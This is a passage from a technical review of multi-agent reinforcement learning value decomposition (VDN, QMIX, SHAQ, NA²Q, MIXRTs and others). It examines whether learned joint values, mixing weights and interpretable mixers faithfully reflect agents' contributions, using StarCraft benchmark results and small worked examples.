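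On several maps, including one with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, agents trained with MAPPO without observations won as often as agents with normal observations. Agents trained with QMIX without observations did well on some harder maps, including MMM2, which has a mixed team of ten. Both versions failed on only four maps. On the others, the agents could do fairly well by repeating a memorised sequence of actions.

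The researchers then tried to reconstruct the joint values of trained QMIX teams from partial information. When they hid every feature of the state and observations, leaving only the time step, the typical error was below 12% of the average joint value on every map except the one with five Marines against six. On that map the error was already 14% with nothing hidden.

This doesn't prove that QMIX's networks didn't use information about the battle, since they may have used the enemies' health, which falls on nearly the same schedule each time. But it does make good calibration easy to achieve on these maps, and therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a team usually earns its 20 points evenly over 40 steps. At step 20, a value that only counted down would predict roughly 10 more points before discounting, which would be about right in most battles. It would predict the same in the rare battle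 where half the team had already died, and an average over all battles would hardly reveal the error. A useful test therefore has to check calibration separately for unusual positions.

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 to prevent memorised play by drawing the units and starting positions at random for every battle. Agents without observations learned no good policy on any of its maps. Hiding all features raised the error in reconstructing QMIX's joint value by at least 12 percentage points on the five-unit SMACv2 maps, compared with at most 7 on any SMAC map. The joint value must therefore vary more with the situation in SMACv2. The experiment can't show whether QMIX's values match the rewards, because it compares the reconstructions with those values.

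### When the team or the task changes

Switching off exploration is the mildest change between training and deployment. The utilities then explain the agents' choices better, because every action is greedy. The learned value can also be closer to the return the team achieves. In the two-state game with a discount factor of 0.9, a team that takes one random action in ten collects 8.83 on average and the greedy team collects 10, while VDN's value settles at 10.20. Q-learning's target assumes that the team acts greedily from the next step on, so the value is meant to estimate the deployed team's return. Pan's penalty moves the value part of the way back towards the exploring team's return.

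Old replay data do more damage. In the same game with a discount factor of 0.99, VDN's value grows without limit if each agent chose action 2 in more than about 10% of the data, even if the current team never chooses it. To test reliance on old data in StarCraft, Wang and colleagues collected all the episodes from one VDN team's training and trained new teams on them without further play. On nine maps, VDN learned poorly from these data, while QTRAN and QPLEX did much better. Wang and colleagues measured only performance, so the success of QTRAN and QPLEX doesn't show that their values were accurate.

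Replacing a teammate can make the predicted team value badly wrong even though an agent's utilities still explain its choice. In the three-action game, suppose both agents have learned to play A, with a joint value of 8. If agent 2 is then replaced with one that plays B, agent 1 has the same history and utilities as before. It still plays A because A has the highest utility, but the team loses 12 instead of gaining the predicted 8.

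An engineer could try to update the forecast by feeding the new teammate's utilities into the old mixer, but training leaves the level of those utilities arbitrary. The two VDN teams from the button game both had a joint value of 1.25, but their agents' utilities for pressing were 0.625 each in one team and 5.625 and −4.375 in the other. If the first agent from one team is paired with the second agent from the other, they still press both buttons and earn 1 point, but their joint value is either −3.75 or 6.25, depending on which team each agent came from.

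*CORD* (Matsuyama, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that most cooperative methods fit their agents too closely to the teammates they trained with, so performance can collapse with new ones. Some earlier methods for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with unfamiliar agents, estimate which of several known types a new teammate belongs to. They fail if the teammate belongs to none of them.

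CORD, which extends QMIX or a related method, adds a controller that assigns each agent a role. The same agent with the same observations may act differently in another role, so a faithful explanation of its choice has to include the role. Matsuyama and colleagues report that CORD outperforms other methods with unseen teams in a resource-collection task and in StarCraft, but this is not evidence that the joint value predicts how well those teams will do.

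A failed teammate has a similar effect to a replaced one, at least until the others can detect the failure. If a repair robot breaks down where its partner can't see it, the partner's history doesn't change, so its utilities and its choice of action don't either. If the partner detects the failure, its network produces new utilities, which still determine its action. But if no robot failed in training, the network was never fitted to such a history, so the loss has not tied these utilities to any reward.

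Unfamiliar maps pose the same problem to varying degrees. SMACv2 tests new combinations of units and positions, but draws them with the same probabilities in training and testing, so it tests how agents handle variety more than how they handle a changed environment. Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX won roughly half of its SMACv2 battles when the sides were equal, and very few when 20 units faced 23. These are again win rates, and a low win rate is compatible with accurate values if the values were also low.

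Changes to the rules can also stop an agent from doing what it chooses. In a harder version of SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues removed the usual block on impossible actions, so that an agent that chose one did nothing. They suspect that the block encourages agents to put heavy weight on attacks, because an agent can't choose an attack that isn't available. An agent trained with the block and deployed without it could therefore choose an unavailable attack because it has the highest utility, and then do nothing.

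## Do the mixing weights show how much each agent contributed?

A mixing weight determines how strongly the joint value responds to one agent's utility. Researchers often call this response the agent's credit, which can be read as the agent's share of the team's success. In the example of advancing and holding, an engineer who reads it that way would conclude that agent 1 matters most in state *s* because its weight is four times agent 2's. To check that conclusion, the engineer needs a measure of contribution that doesn't come from the mixer.

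### Two measures of contribution

The difference reward compares the team's result with the result it would have had if one agent had taken a default action, usually doing nothing:

$$D_i = G(\mathbf{a}) - G(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, d_i)$$

Here *G* is the team's result, **a**₋ᵢ are the teammates' actions and *d_i* is agent *i*'s default action.

The Shapley value comes from game theory. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time, records how much the result improves when agent *i* joins, and averages this over every possible order:

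$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big)$$

*N* is the whole team of *n* agents, and *v(C)* is the result when only the agents in group *C* take part.

The two measures can disagree even in the button game. In the table, both agents press, and an absent agent counts as not pressing. The table also includes a variant in which the team earns 1 only if both press.

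| | One press is enough | Both must press |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward of each agent | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When one press is enough and both agents press, the team would still earn 1 if one of them hadn't, so both difference rewards are 0. The Shapley value averages what an agent adds over both orders of joining. The first to join adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each agent's Shapley value is 0.5. Both results are valid. The difference reward measures what the team would lose without that agent, and the Shapley value gives each agent a fair share of the reward. Anyone who makes a claim about an agent's contribution therefore has to state what they compare the agent's behaviour with.

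Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, list the properties that make Shapley values attractive for explanation. The values add up to the team's result, a participant that never changes the result gets zero, and two participants that always add the same amount get equal shares. Difference rewards lack the first property, since they add up to 0 in one column of the table and 2 in the other. Heuillet and colleagues also point out that a Shapley value can't explain one specific action, because it is an average contribution to the overall reward.

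Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A team of ten has 1,024 possible groups, and the simulator has to produce a result for each. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that needs less computation, called Agent Importance. At each step of a test run, the method copies the simulator once per agent, replaces that agent's action with doing nothing in its copy, and subtracts the resulting team reward from the real one. The average of these differences is the agent's importance. A team of ten needs ten extra simulator steps for each real one.

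Mahjoub and colleagues report that Agent Importance correlates strongly with true Shapley values in a foraging task and a warehouse task, and with individual rewards where the simulator provides them. The measure needs no mixer or utilities, so it works on any deployed team that an engineer can run in a simulator.

However, it counts only the reward at the same step, and some useful actions increase the reward only later. In Checkers, a task that Sunehag and colleagues designed to test VDN, one agent earns the team 10 points for every apple it eats and loses 10 for every lemon, while its partner earns or loses only 1. A wall of lemons blocks the apples, so the partner should clear a path by eating lemons. Each lemon the partner eats has a difference of −1 at that step, so the partner's importance would be negative, even though the first agent would lose 10 points per lemon if it had to clear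 the path itself. Comparing the rewards of whole episodes would show the benefit.

### The early case for reading credit from values

The earliest evidence that a decomposition can reflect contributions is a 2017 plot from the Fetch task, in which each VDN agent's utility mostly rose before its own pick-ups and returns. Sunehag and colleagues highlighted one moment when agent 2's utility spiked just before the agent dropped off its object. VDN has no learned mixing weights, so any information about contribution has to be in the utilities.

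This is a success, since the network had only the team's total reward to learn from. But a utility that rises before a reward shows that the agent's history predicts the reward, not necessarily that the agent is about to earn it. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes VDN's credit as depending on how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return.

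Suppose agent 1 is standing idle at the drop-off point and can see its partner arriving, but the partner's view is too narrow to show how close it is to the drop-off point. VDN would fit the coming reward by raising agent 1's utilities for all its actions equally. Agent 1's line on the plot would spike, although none of its actions at that moment would change the reward. In Fetch, each agent can usually predict its own scoring better than its partner's, which helps explain why the plot looks sensible.

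Even in Fetch, the points an agent scores don't necessarily equal its contribution. After a delivery, a new object becomes available to either player. If one agent had stayed at home, the other might have collected the object a little later, so the team would have lost some time but perhaps not all 8 points.

### Credit from the mixer's slopes

QMIX's mixing weights can differ between agents, and two groups examined them in 2022. Both defined an agent's credit as the slope of the joint value with respect to that agent's utility, ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, which is called gradient credit. If the mixer is linear, this slope is the agent's weight.

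Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting QMIX*, justify this definition with a Taylor expansion. Near any point, the joint value is roughly a constant plus each utility multiplied by its slope, so they interpret a larger slope as a larger impact. To measure how evenly the slopes are spread, they divide each slope *g_i* by the total and compute the entropy of the resulting shares:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g'_i\log g'_i,\qquad g'_i=\frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}$$

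The entropy is 1 when all agents have the same slope and 0 when only one agent has a nonzero slope. In the earlier example, the entropy is 0.72 in state *s*, where the weights are 2 and 0.5, and 0.21 in state *s′*, where the weights are 0.1 and 3.

Zhao and colleagues recorded the entropy throughout QMIX's training on ten tasks. Four are shown here.

| Task | 5th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
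| 10 cars at a junction | 0.931 | 0.975 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 0.870 | 0.972 |
| Mixed team of 10 (MMM2) | 0.961 | 0.988 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

They concluded that QMIX gives its agents nearly equal credit. The entropy values rule out one agent dominating a large team, but they are consistent with considerable differences between agents. If five agents in a team of ten had slopes 1.6 times as large as those of the other five, the entropy would still be 0.988, which is the median on MMM2. The recorded values are also averages over batches, so the slopes may have been more uneven at individual moments.

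Their other test is more convincing. They built QMIX-simple, a version of QMIX that adds up the utilities before they enter the mixer. The mixer can still scale the sum differently in each state, but all agents share the same slope in any given state. Over five runs per task, QMIX-simple performed almost as well as QMIX. It did slightly worse on a map with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, and better on MMM2. The teams therefore hardly needed any differences QMIX learns between its agents' weights.

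Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*. At every training epoch, they randomly reordered the utilities entering QMIX's mixer, so it couldn't learn a weight for any particular agent. On two StarCraft maps, teams trained this way did about as well as ordinary QMIX teams.

Liu and colleagues also found that the credits in the two versions had similar distributions. This comparison is weaker, because they turned the slopes into shares with a softmax, which can hide differences between small slopes. Slopes of 0.1 and 0.3 become shares of 45% and 55%, whereas Zhao's method would give 25% and 75%.

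Liu and colleagues then built a small game called Turn, in which two agents take turns eating their own apples. Fences trap the agent waiting its turn, and the team loses points if that agent moves. In one plotted episode, QMIX sometimes gave the trapped agent more credit than the free one. They treat this as a failure, but whether it is one depends on the default action against which an agent's contribution is measured. A trapped agent that stands still contributes nothing if the default is also standing still, but it does contribute if the default is a random action, because a random action could incur the penalty.

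Both groups modified QMIX to make the agents' credits differ more. Zhao and colleagues penalized high entropy. Liu and colleagues trained the mixer so that each agent could be identified from its sequence of credits over an episode. Both methods matched or beat QMIX on the StarCraft maps tested, with larger gains on harder maps. In Turn, the two agents' credits now rose alternately. But neither addition contains information about which agents contributed. The mixer can lower the entropy by giving a larger slope to any agent, including an idle one. More distinct credits can therefore help training without explaining the agents' contributions more accurately.

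### Why a slope is not a contribution

VDN gives every agent a slope of 1, even one whose actions have no effect, so equal slopes don't mean equal contributions. A slope measures how much the joint value changes when an agent's utility changes. The agent's contribution also depends on how much its utility changes when it changes its action.

A slope also depends on the scale of the utility, which QMIX's training does not fix. In the example of advancing and holding, agent 2's utilities are 4 for firing and 2 for retreating. Dividing them by eight and multiplying agent 2's weight by eight in both states does not change any joint value or action. In state *s*, the result is as follows.

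| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's weight | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 2's weight | 0.5 | 4 |
| Entropy of the weights | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Loss if agent 1 holds instead of advancing | 4 | 4 |
| Loss if agent 2 retreats instead of firing | 1 | 1 |

After the change, agent 2 has the larger weight instead of agent 1, although the team behaves identically. The entropy also rises, so Zhao's measure depends partly on scale. The agents' utilities may well have had similar scales in Zhao's experiments, since QMIX agents usually share one network. But training doesn't guarantee this, so the size of a weight alone isn't evidence of an agent's contribution.

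The last two rows of the table don't depend on the scale. Each is a difference reward computed from the learned joint value, with the alternative action as the default. These rewards are a better basis than the weights for claims about contribution, and anyone who keeps the mixer and has access to the state can compute them.

This calculation is only as accurate as the learned joint value. In Son and colleagues' three-action game, if agent 1 plays A, the team's payoff is 20 higher when agent 2 plays A than when it plays B. QMIX learned the same joint value for both combinations, so the calculation would assign agent 2's choice a contribution of 0.

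With VDN, the calculation is even simpler because the loss equals the gap between the agent's two utilities. In the button game with uniform data, this gap is 0.5, the same as the Shapley value. The two match because the gap equals the Banzhaf value when teammates press half the time, and with two agents the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value is the average difference that an agent's press makes over all possible groups of teammates.

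The match disappears in larger teams or when the data change. With ten agents pressing at random, each agent's gap is 1/512, but its Shapley value is 1/10 because the ten equal shares must add up to 1. If two agents each press 90% of the time, the gap is 0.1, but the Shapley value is still 0.5. Some newer mixers, such as SHAQ, build the Shapley value into training instead of relying on such coincidences.

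Other researchers also doubt that learned credit is easy to interpret. Mahjoub and colleagues write that it is hard to connect specific actions to later rewards in VDN and QMIX, because the whole system learns together. In *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023) consider credit from a mixing network less interpretable than credit from Shapley values or marginal contributions, and they see this as an obstacle where security matters. Both groups make these points to motivate their own methods.

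### Replacing the state with noise or zeros

The mixing weights can reflect which agents matter at each moment only if the mixer receives information about the game's current state. Marchesini and colleagues tested whether teams still learn without that information. They trained several methods in SMACLite, a lighter version of the StarCraft benchmark in which a complete victory earns a return of 20. They replaced the mixer's state input with either random numbers between 0 and 1 or zeros, and left the agents' own observations unchanged.

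With the original training settings, random noise made QMIX significantly worse. QPLEX did about as well with noise as with the state on a map called 5s10z, and slightly worse with noise on two others. On 5s10z, QPLEX did better with zeros than with the state. The researchers then searched for better training settings for the noise and zero versions, and reported these average returns on 5s10z.

| Mixer's input | QMIX | QPLEX |
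|---|---|---|
| State | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Random noise | 14.5 ± 1.4 | 18.0 ± 0.6 |
| Zeros | 14.7 ± 0.1 | 18.3 ± 0.8 |

QMIX lost about 7% of its return with zeros in place of the state and 8% with noise. QPLEX gained about 2 points in both cases, but its results with the state varied by about as much. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the noise may help by making the agents explore more.

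When zeros replace the state, QMIX's hypernetworks produce the same weights at every step of every battle, so an agent's weight can't rise when its role becomes critical or fall when it dies. When noise replaces the state, the weights change, but the changes are unrelated to the battle. QPLEX's weights can still respond to the agents' actions, which its mixer also receives, but not to the state. Teams trained in these ways still earned most of the available return, so good performance is not evidence that the weights track the agents' contributions.

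Marchesini and colleagues compared returns and didn't check the weights against any measure of contribution, so their experiment doesn't show that weights trained with the state are meaningless. A mixer that receives the state could learn weights that closely follow the battle even if the team would play almost as well without them.

When Rashid and colleagues introduced QMIX in 2018, they tested the mixer's inputs and got better results with the state. The newer results also support using the state in QMIX, though less strongly, but are evidence against using it in QPLEX. Training settings may explain part of the disagreement, since QMIX's results depend heavily on tuning. The tuned results also come from a single map. It is probably safest to conclude that the state sometimes helps the mixer, but the benefit varies with the method and the settings.

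### Lazy and redundant agents

An explanation of how much each agent contributed should at least identify a "lazy" agent. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a weaker footballer who learns to stop shooting because a better teammate's shots earn more reward.

VDN was meant to prevent laziness, but VDN agents with separate networks still suffered from it in the hardest version of Fetch, where a single corridor connects the two sides of the map. Agents that shared a network and received a label for their role learned the task perfectly. VDN's weights are 1 for every agent in both teams, so we can't use them to tell the teams apart.

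An idle agent has a difference reward of 0, but a redundant agent can too. In the button game, an agent that never presses gets 0, and so does an agent that presses when its partner also does. The Shapley value distinguishes the two cases. If only one agent presses, it gets 1 and the idle agent gets 0, because the idle agent adds nothing whichever order the agents join in. If both press, each gets 0.5.

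Which measure is more useful depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to remove one agent needs the difference reward, because either pressing agent can be removed as long as the other remains. The two zeros do not justify removing both. The Shapley value is better for dividing a bonus fairly or finding out which agents learned to do their job.

Maintenance planning raises the same issue. Suppose all four components work in the four-component system that Bhustali and colleagues studied. If the system needs all of them, each one's difference reward is the full value of keeping the system running. If it needs only one, each difference reward is zero. Each component's Shapley value is a quarter of the full value in both cases, so it doesn't show that three components are spare in the second.

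QMIX's weights are also an unreliable measure of contribution. If an agent's actions never affect the reward, the mixer can give it a weight of zero. It can also give the agent a weight of 5, if the agent's utility is 2 for every action and the bias subtracts the resulting 10. The joint values are the same in both cases, so the loss does not favour the smaller weight.

Redundant agents can also make learning harder. In *The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation*, Singh and Rosman (2023) found that VDN and QMIX both performed worse as the number of unneeded agents grew. They note that designers of practical systems rarely know exactly how many agents a task requires.

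Singh and Rosman's alternative, the relevance decomposition network, learns the joint value separately. It then divides that value among the agents' inputs using layerwise relevance propagation, a technique that traces a network's output back through its layers. Each agent learns from its own share as a local reward. They report that extra agents didn't affect this method's performance. This suggests that the shares are useful for training, but whether they agree with difference rewards or Shapley values would need a separate test.

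## Are mixers designed to be interpretable more faithful?

QMIX's mixer is hard to interpret partly because it is a neural network. Several groups have therefore replaced the mixer, or the agents' own networks, with parts that people can inspect, such as short sums, decision trees and named concepts. The usual argument is that if the joint value is, for example, a sum of a few visible terms, a list of those terms can't misrepresent how the model computed it.

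This is correct for the joint value. But the agents act on their utilities, so it matters whether the interpretable part is in the mixer or in the agents.

### Sums with visible terms

Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, built a mixer with one term for each agent and one for each pair of agents:

$$Q_{tot}=f_0(s)+\sum_i \alpha_i f_i(Q_i)+\sum_{i<j}\alpha_{ij}f_{ij}(Q_i,Q_j)$$

Each *f* is a small network with non-negative weights, so raising a utility never lowers the joint value. The credits α are positive and sum to 1. An attention mechanism computes them from the state and a summary of each agent's history. A user can plot each *f_i* as a curve and each *f_ij* as a heatmap, and see how much every term adds. Terms for groups of three improved performance further, but Liu, Zhu and Chen stopped at pairs because larger groups are hard to plot.

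In a foraging task where agents had to combine their skill levels to collect food, two agents received credits of 0.02 and 0.03 for their individual terms and 0.10 for their joint term. The researchers concluded from this that the two had learned to cooperate.

However, training doesn't determine how value divides between single and pair terms. Suppose a two-agent team has three equal credits of 1/3, and its terms are 6Q₁, 6Q₂ and 0 for the pair. The joint value is 2Q₁ + 2Q₂, and it stays the same if the terms become 3Q₁, 3Q₂ and 3Q₁ + 3Q₂. The agents appear to work separately under the first split, while half of the value appears to come from cooperation under the second. A standard remedy is to require that the pair term average zero when one agent's utility is held fixed, but NA²Q has no such rule. Still, ten training runs on one StarCraft map produced similar single-agent curves, so training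 may settle on a similar split in practice.

The pair terms also use the same ELU function as QMIX's mixer, so for given credits they can represent two agents being worth more together, but not one agent making the other redundant, as happens in the button game.

NA²Q also displays a mask over each agent's observation, which its designers interpret as showing where the agent is looking when it decides. A separate network produces the mask by trying to reconstruct the observation from its masked version while keeping the mask values small. For one feature with value *o* and mask value *m*, the loss is

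$$(o-mo)^2+m$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best mask value of *m* = 1 − 1/(2*o*²) when |*o*| is larger than about 0.71, and the best value is 0 otherwise. A feature with value 3 gets a mask of 0.94, a feature with value 1 gets 0.5, and a feature with value 0.5 gets 0. The best mask therefore depends on how large the feature values are, not on whether the agent uses them. If empty cells are zeros and food has a positive level, the mask would highlight food even for an agent that ignored it.

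Real masks may contain somewhat more information about the task, because the summary used to produce them is also used to compute the credits and so is trained partly on the team's reward. But the agent's utility network never receives the mask, so the mask is not evidence of what the agent used to choose its action.

### Credits with a Shapley interpretation

In *SHAQ*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to give the credits a meaning from game theory. They started with the Shapley value, which is an agent's average contribution over all the orders in which the team could form, and extended it to tasks with many steps. SHAQ adds up the utilities of greedy actions exactly as VDN does, but it multiplies the utility of any other action by a learned factor. A network computes this factor by comparing the action's utility with the average utilities of randomly drawn groups of teammates.

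The Shapley interpretation depends on several assumptions:

- Every group of agents has a reward of its own, which is never negative.
- Two separate groups never lose by merging, so the best value of the merged group is at least the sum of their best values.
- Each agent's optimal credit is a positive multiple of the team's optimal value, minus a bias that is never negative. The biases, each divided by its agent's multiplier, add up to zero.

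Redundant agents violate the assumption about merging. In the button game, each agent could earn 1 alone, but together they still earn only 1. The predator-prey task that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used to test SHAQ violates the assumption about rewards, because the team loses up to 2 points when one predator tries to catch prey alone.

The assumption that the biases are non-negative and add up to zero causes a deeper problem, because it means every bias must be zero. Each credit is then a positive multiple of the team's value. An agent that never affects the reward should get a credit of 0, but it can only get this if the whole team's value is 0. The researchers nonetheless list the ability to identify such agents among the advantages of their Shapley value.

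The SHAQ paper also derives that all agents get equal credit when everyone acts optimally, regardless of their roles. Suppose a team of three is worth 12, two agents are interchangeable and the third never affects the reward. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 0, but SHAQ's ideal credits are 4, 4 and 4.

This matters most at deployment, because deployed agents act greedily. On a StarCraft map with three Marines on each side, SHAQ's greedy agents had values of 5.59, 5.54 and 5.48. The values for VDN, which doesn't use Shapley theory, were 5.65, 5.62 and 5.58. SHAQ's values differed more when agents took random actions 80% of the time. Two attacking agents had values of 5.29 and 4.10, while a third that was out of range and facing away from the enemy had 0.84. SHAQ's values therefore distinguish between agents mainly when some of them act badly, which should be rare in a well-trained team.

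### What a readable mixer can explain

QLLM (2025) replaces the learned credit function with code written by a language model. Suppose the code weights each soldier's utility by its share of the team's remaining health. Anyone can check this rule, and it removes some of the ambiguity in QMIX's utilities because the mixer can no longer rescale its weights to offset a change in an agent's utilities. But health can be a poor measure of contribution, since a healthy soldier hiding behind the others would get the largest weight.

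Readable mixers are also limited as explanations of behaviour because, like any other mixer, they are not used at deployment, and because their inputs may be opaque. For example, NA²Q's agents are the same kind of recurrent network as QMIX's. An engineer can trace the joint value back to the agents' utilities exactly, but cannot explain why the utilities have those values.

The designers' best reply is that the credits shaped the agents during training, so the credits can help explain how the agents learned their behaviour. That much is right, because the mixer's slopes scale the corrections that reach the agents. When Liu, Zhu and Chen removed NA²Q's attention credits and retrained the teams, performance fell noticeably on hard StarCraft maps.

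An explanation of learning has to use the slopes, which can be very different from the displayed contributions. Suppose two agents have equal credits, both utilities are 0.5, and their terms are 3 + 0.1Q₁ and 2Q₂ − 1. The first term is 3.05 and the second is 0, but the second term's slope is 20 times larger.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the term | 3.05 | 0 |
| Slope of the term | 0.1 | 2 |

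Agent 1's term is much larger, but agent 2 receives twenty times the correction. An engineer can compute these slopes just as exactly for an ordinary QMIX mixer. The readable formula only makes it easier to see where they come from.

To explain a habit, an engineer needs copies of the mixer and the replay data from the period when the agent learned it, rather than the final mixer. The corrections that produced the habit may have come from thousands of earlier updates, when the credits were different.

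### Agents made of decision trees

*MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) makes the agents themselves more readable by building them from soft decision trees. Each node of an ordinary decision tree tests a condition, such as whether an enemy is close, and sends each case left or right. A node in a soft tree instead computes the probability of going left from a weighted sum of all the agent's observations and its memory. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path.

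In MIXRTs, every leaf holds one number. A tree's output *m* is the average of its leaf numbers, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The tree multiplies this output by a fixed list **w** with one number per action, and the agent adds up the results from 32 trees:

$$Q_i(h_i,\cdot)=\sum_{k=1}^{32}m_k\,\mathbf{w}_k$$

The outputs *m_k* also serve as the agent's memory at the next step.

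These trees run at deployment, so an accurate account of them also explains how the agent chose. That makes MIXRTs a stronger case for faithfulness than NA²Q or SHAQ. Using trees also lowers performance only slightly. The table shows win rates on three hard StarCraft maps for teams with the same kind of mixer.

| Agents | 5 Marines against 6 | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots each | 8 Marines against 9 |
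|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | 69.2% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| Soft trees | 71.9% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The deployed agent is still harder to interpret than a picture of one tree suggests. Each of its 32 trees has depth 3 and eight leaves, and all 256 leaves contribute to every utility. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, however, explain a decision by following the path from the root to the chosen leaf.

A single tree can't represent most choices. Suppose its list is 3 for attacking, 1 for staying and −2 for retreating. If the tree's output is positive, attacking ranks first, and if it is negative, retreating does. Staying never ranks first, so an agent that stays must do so because of several trees combined. On the smallest map, the trained system has 20,880 adjustable numbers, fewer than half of QMIX's 46,058 but still far too many to read one by one.

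The mixer in MIXRTs also consists of trees. It gives each agent a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1:

$$Q_{tot}=\sum_i W_iQ_i$$

The designers call this a linear mixer and prove that each agent's greedy action maximises the joint value. The proof treats the weights as constants, but the trees that compute them take the utilities as input as well as the state, so changing a utility can also change the weights.

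Suppose agent 2's utility is 5, and raising agent 1's utility from 1 to 2 raises agent 1's weight from 0.1 to 0.5. The joint value then falls from 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, so the design as described doesn't guarantee monotonicity or IGM. An agent's weight also isn't the slope of the joint value with respect to that agent's utility, even though the formula looks like a simple weighted sum.

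### Concepts inside the agents

*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also changed the agents and kept QMIX's mixer. In its method, ELV, each agent converts its history into 16 concepts. For each concept, the network computes a "present" version and an "absent" version, each a list of 16 numbers, and blends them according to the probability that the concept is present. It then weights the concepts by their relevance to the team's situation and their interactions with teammates' concepts. The utilities are a linear function of the weighted sum.

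The concepts have no names during training. A separate decoder learns to reconstruct the agent's observation from them, and the researchers then match each observed feature with a concept that strongly affects how that feature is reconstructed. On a map with three Stalkers against five Zealots, they matched concept 2 with the first enemy. This label reflects what the decoder extracts from the concept, which may differ from what the utilities depend on.

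The 16 concepts don't force the agent to simplify its history much either, because they have 256 numbers in total and the agent's memory has only 64. The absent version of a concept also comes from the agent's history, so marking the first enemy as absent doesn't necessarily remove the information about it.

At execution, ELV computes its summary of the team's situation from all the agents' concepts. The agents would therefore have to share their concepts at every step, although Sun and colleagues describe execution as decentralised. A faithful explanation of one agent's choice then has to include its teammates' concepts.

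Sharing may also explain part of ELV's success. In a foraging task, its final returns were similar whether agents could see two, four or eight cells away. Another method, MA²E, did much worse with the two shorter ranges, even though it used the same mixer.

### How the designers checked their explanations

All of these tests took place in simulators. The performance column gives each group's own comparison with other methods.

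| Method | Benchmarks | Performance | Checks on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NA²Q | Foraging, 12 StarCraft maps | Best or nearly best on most tasks | Example pictures, plots across training runs |
| SHAQ | Predator-prey, 11 StarCraft maps | Best on five of the six harder maps in the main results | Example pictures |
| MIXRTs | Landmark covering, 9 StarCraft maps | Close to the best method on most maps | Example pictures, user study, hiding observations |
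| ELV | Foraging, 12 StarCraft maps, 6 SMACv2 scenarios | Best on the hardest maps | Example pictures, switching concepts on or off |

The performance claims depend on the experimental set-up. SHAQ did very well in its designers' tests, but when Liu, Zhu and Chen tested it against NA²Q, it matched NA²Q on only one of the harder StarCraft maps. They gave every method the same learning rate, whereas SHAQ's designers had tuned it for each map. Even good performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

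Example pictures are weak evidence because people can usually find an explanation that fits the numbers. In one NA²Q picture, agent 2 was drawing enemies after it, and its high contribution of 1.089 seemed to reflect this important role. Across many battles, the same agent's contributions were mostly negative. The researchers suggested that this was also because it drew enemies, which got it killed earlier. Both accounts may be true, but neither result tests an explanation that fits high and low values equally well.

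In the more systematic MIXRTs user study, twenty people who didn't know which method they were judging rated how well the agents' credits matched pictures from battles, on a scale from 1 to 5. MIXRTs scored 4.05, VDN 3.26 and QMIX 3.00. These ratings measure plausibility, so a display that gave the highest numbers to soldiers near the enemy might score just as well, even if it had no connection to the trained networks.

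Liu, Zhu and colleagues also intervened on the agents. They ranked the observed features by importance at every step, using the weights in the trees, then set some features to zero and let the agents choose again. The table shows the resulting win rates.

| Features set to zero | 3 Marines each | 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots each | 5 Marines against 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 63.4% |
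| Least important 10% | 96.8% | 100% | 41.8% |
| Most important 10% | 63.8% | 41.2% | 0% |

This is the best evidence in the group that an explanation reflects something the running agents use, but it has some weaknesses. In StarCraft, zeros also mean that a unit is dead or out of sight, so the change may make the agent act as if a nearby enemy had vanished. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with hiding a random 10% of the features, and it measured wins, not whether a particular feature explained a particular action.

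Sun and colleagues switched individual concepts on or off in trained ELV agents and ran ten battles for each setting. The unmodified team won all ten. With the concept for the third enemy off, it won none, and with the concept for the first enemy off, it won one. With either teammate concept off, it won nine. The drops to zero and one are too large to be chance, but a drop of one or two wins could be, since a team that normally wins three-quarters of its battles would still win ten in a row about 6% of the time.

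They show that the agents depend on those concepts, but not that the labels are right, because damaging any essential part of a network can make the agents lose a battle. One plotted battle gives some further evidence for concept 2's label, since the concept's activity fell when the first enemy moved away and dropped sharply when that enemy died. A more direct test would be to switch off concept 2 and check whether the agents stop attacking the first enemy but keep attacking the others.

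## Can an agent's motives be inferred from its values?

Suppose a warehouse robot stops at a door and waits instead of going in. Someone who asks what it was after could get any of these answers:

- Preference: "At this point, it ranks waiting above entering."
- Intended outcome: "It is waiting so that no thief gets in."
- Lasting goal: "It protects the goods, here and anywhere else."

A preference compares two actions after the same history. An intended outcome adds a future event that explains the choice. A lasting goal also covers what the robot would do in situations that haven't occurred, such as someone moving the goods to another room.

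The robot's utilities support the claim about preference because they rank its actions and so predict its choice. This is enough for economists who work with revealed preference, since they define preferences by choices. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" requires only slightly more. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

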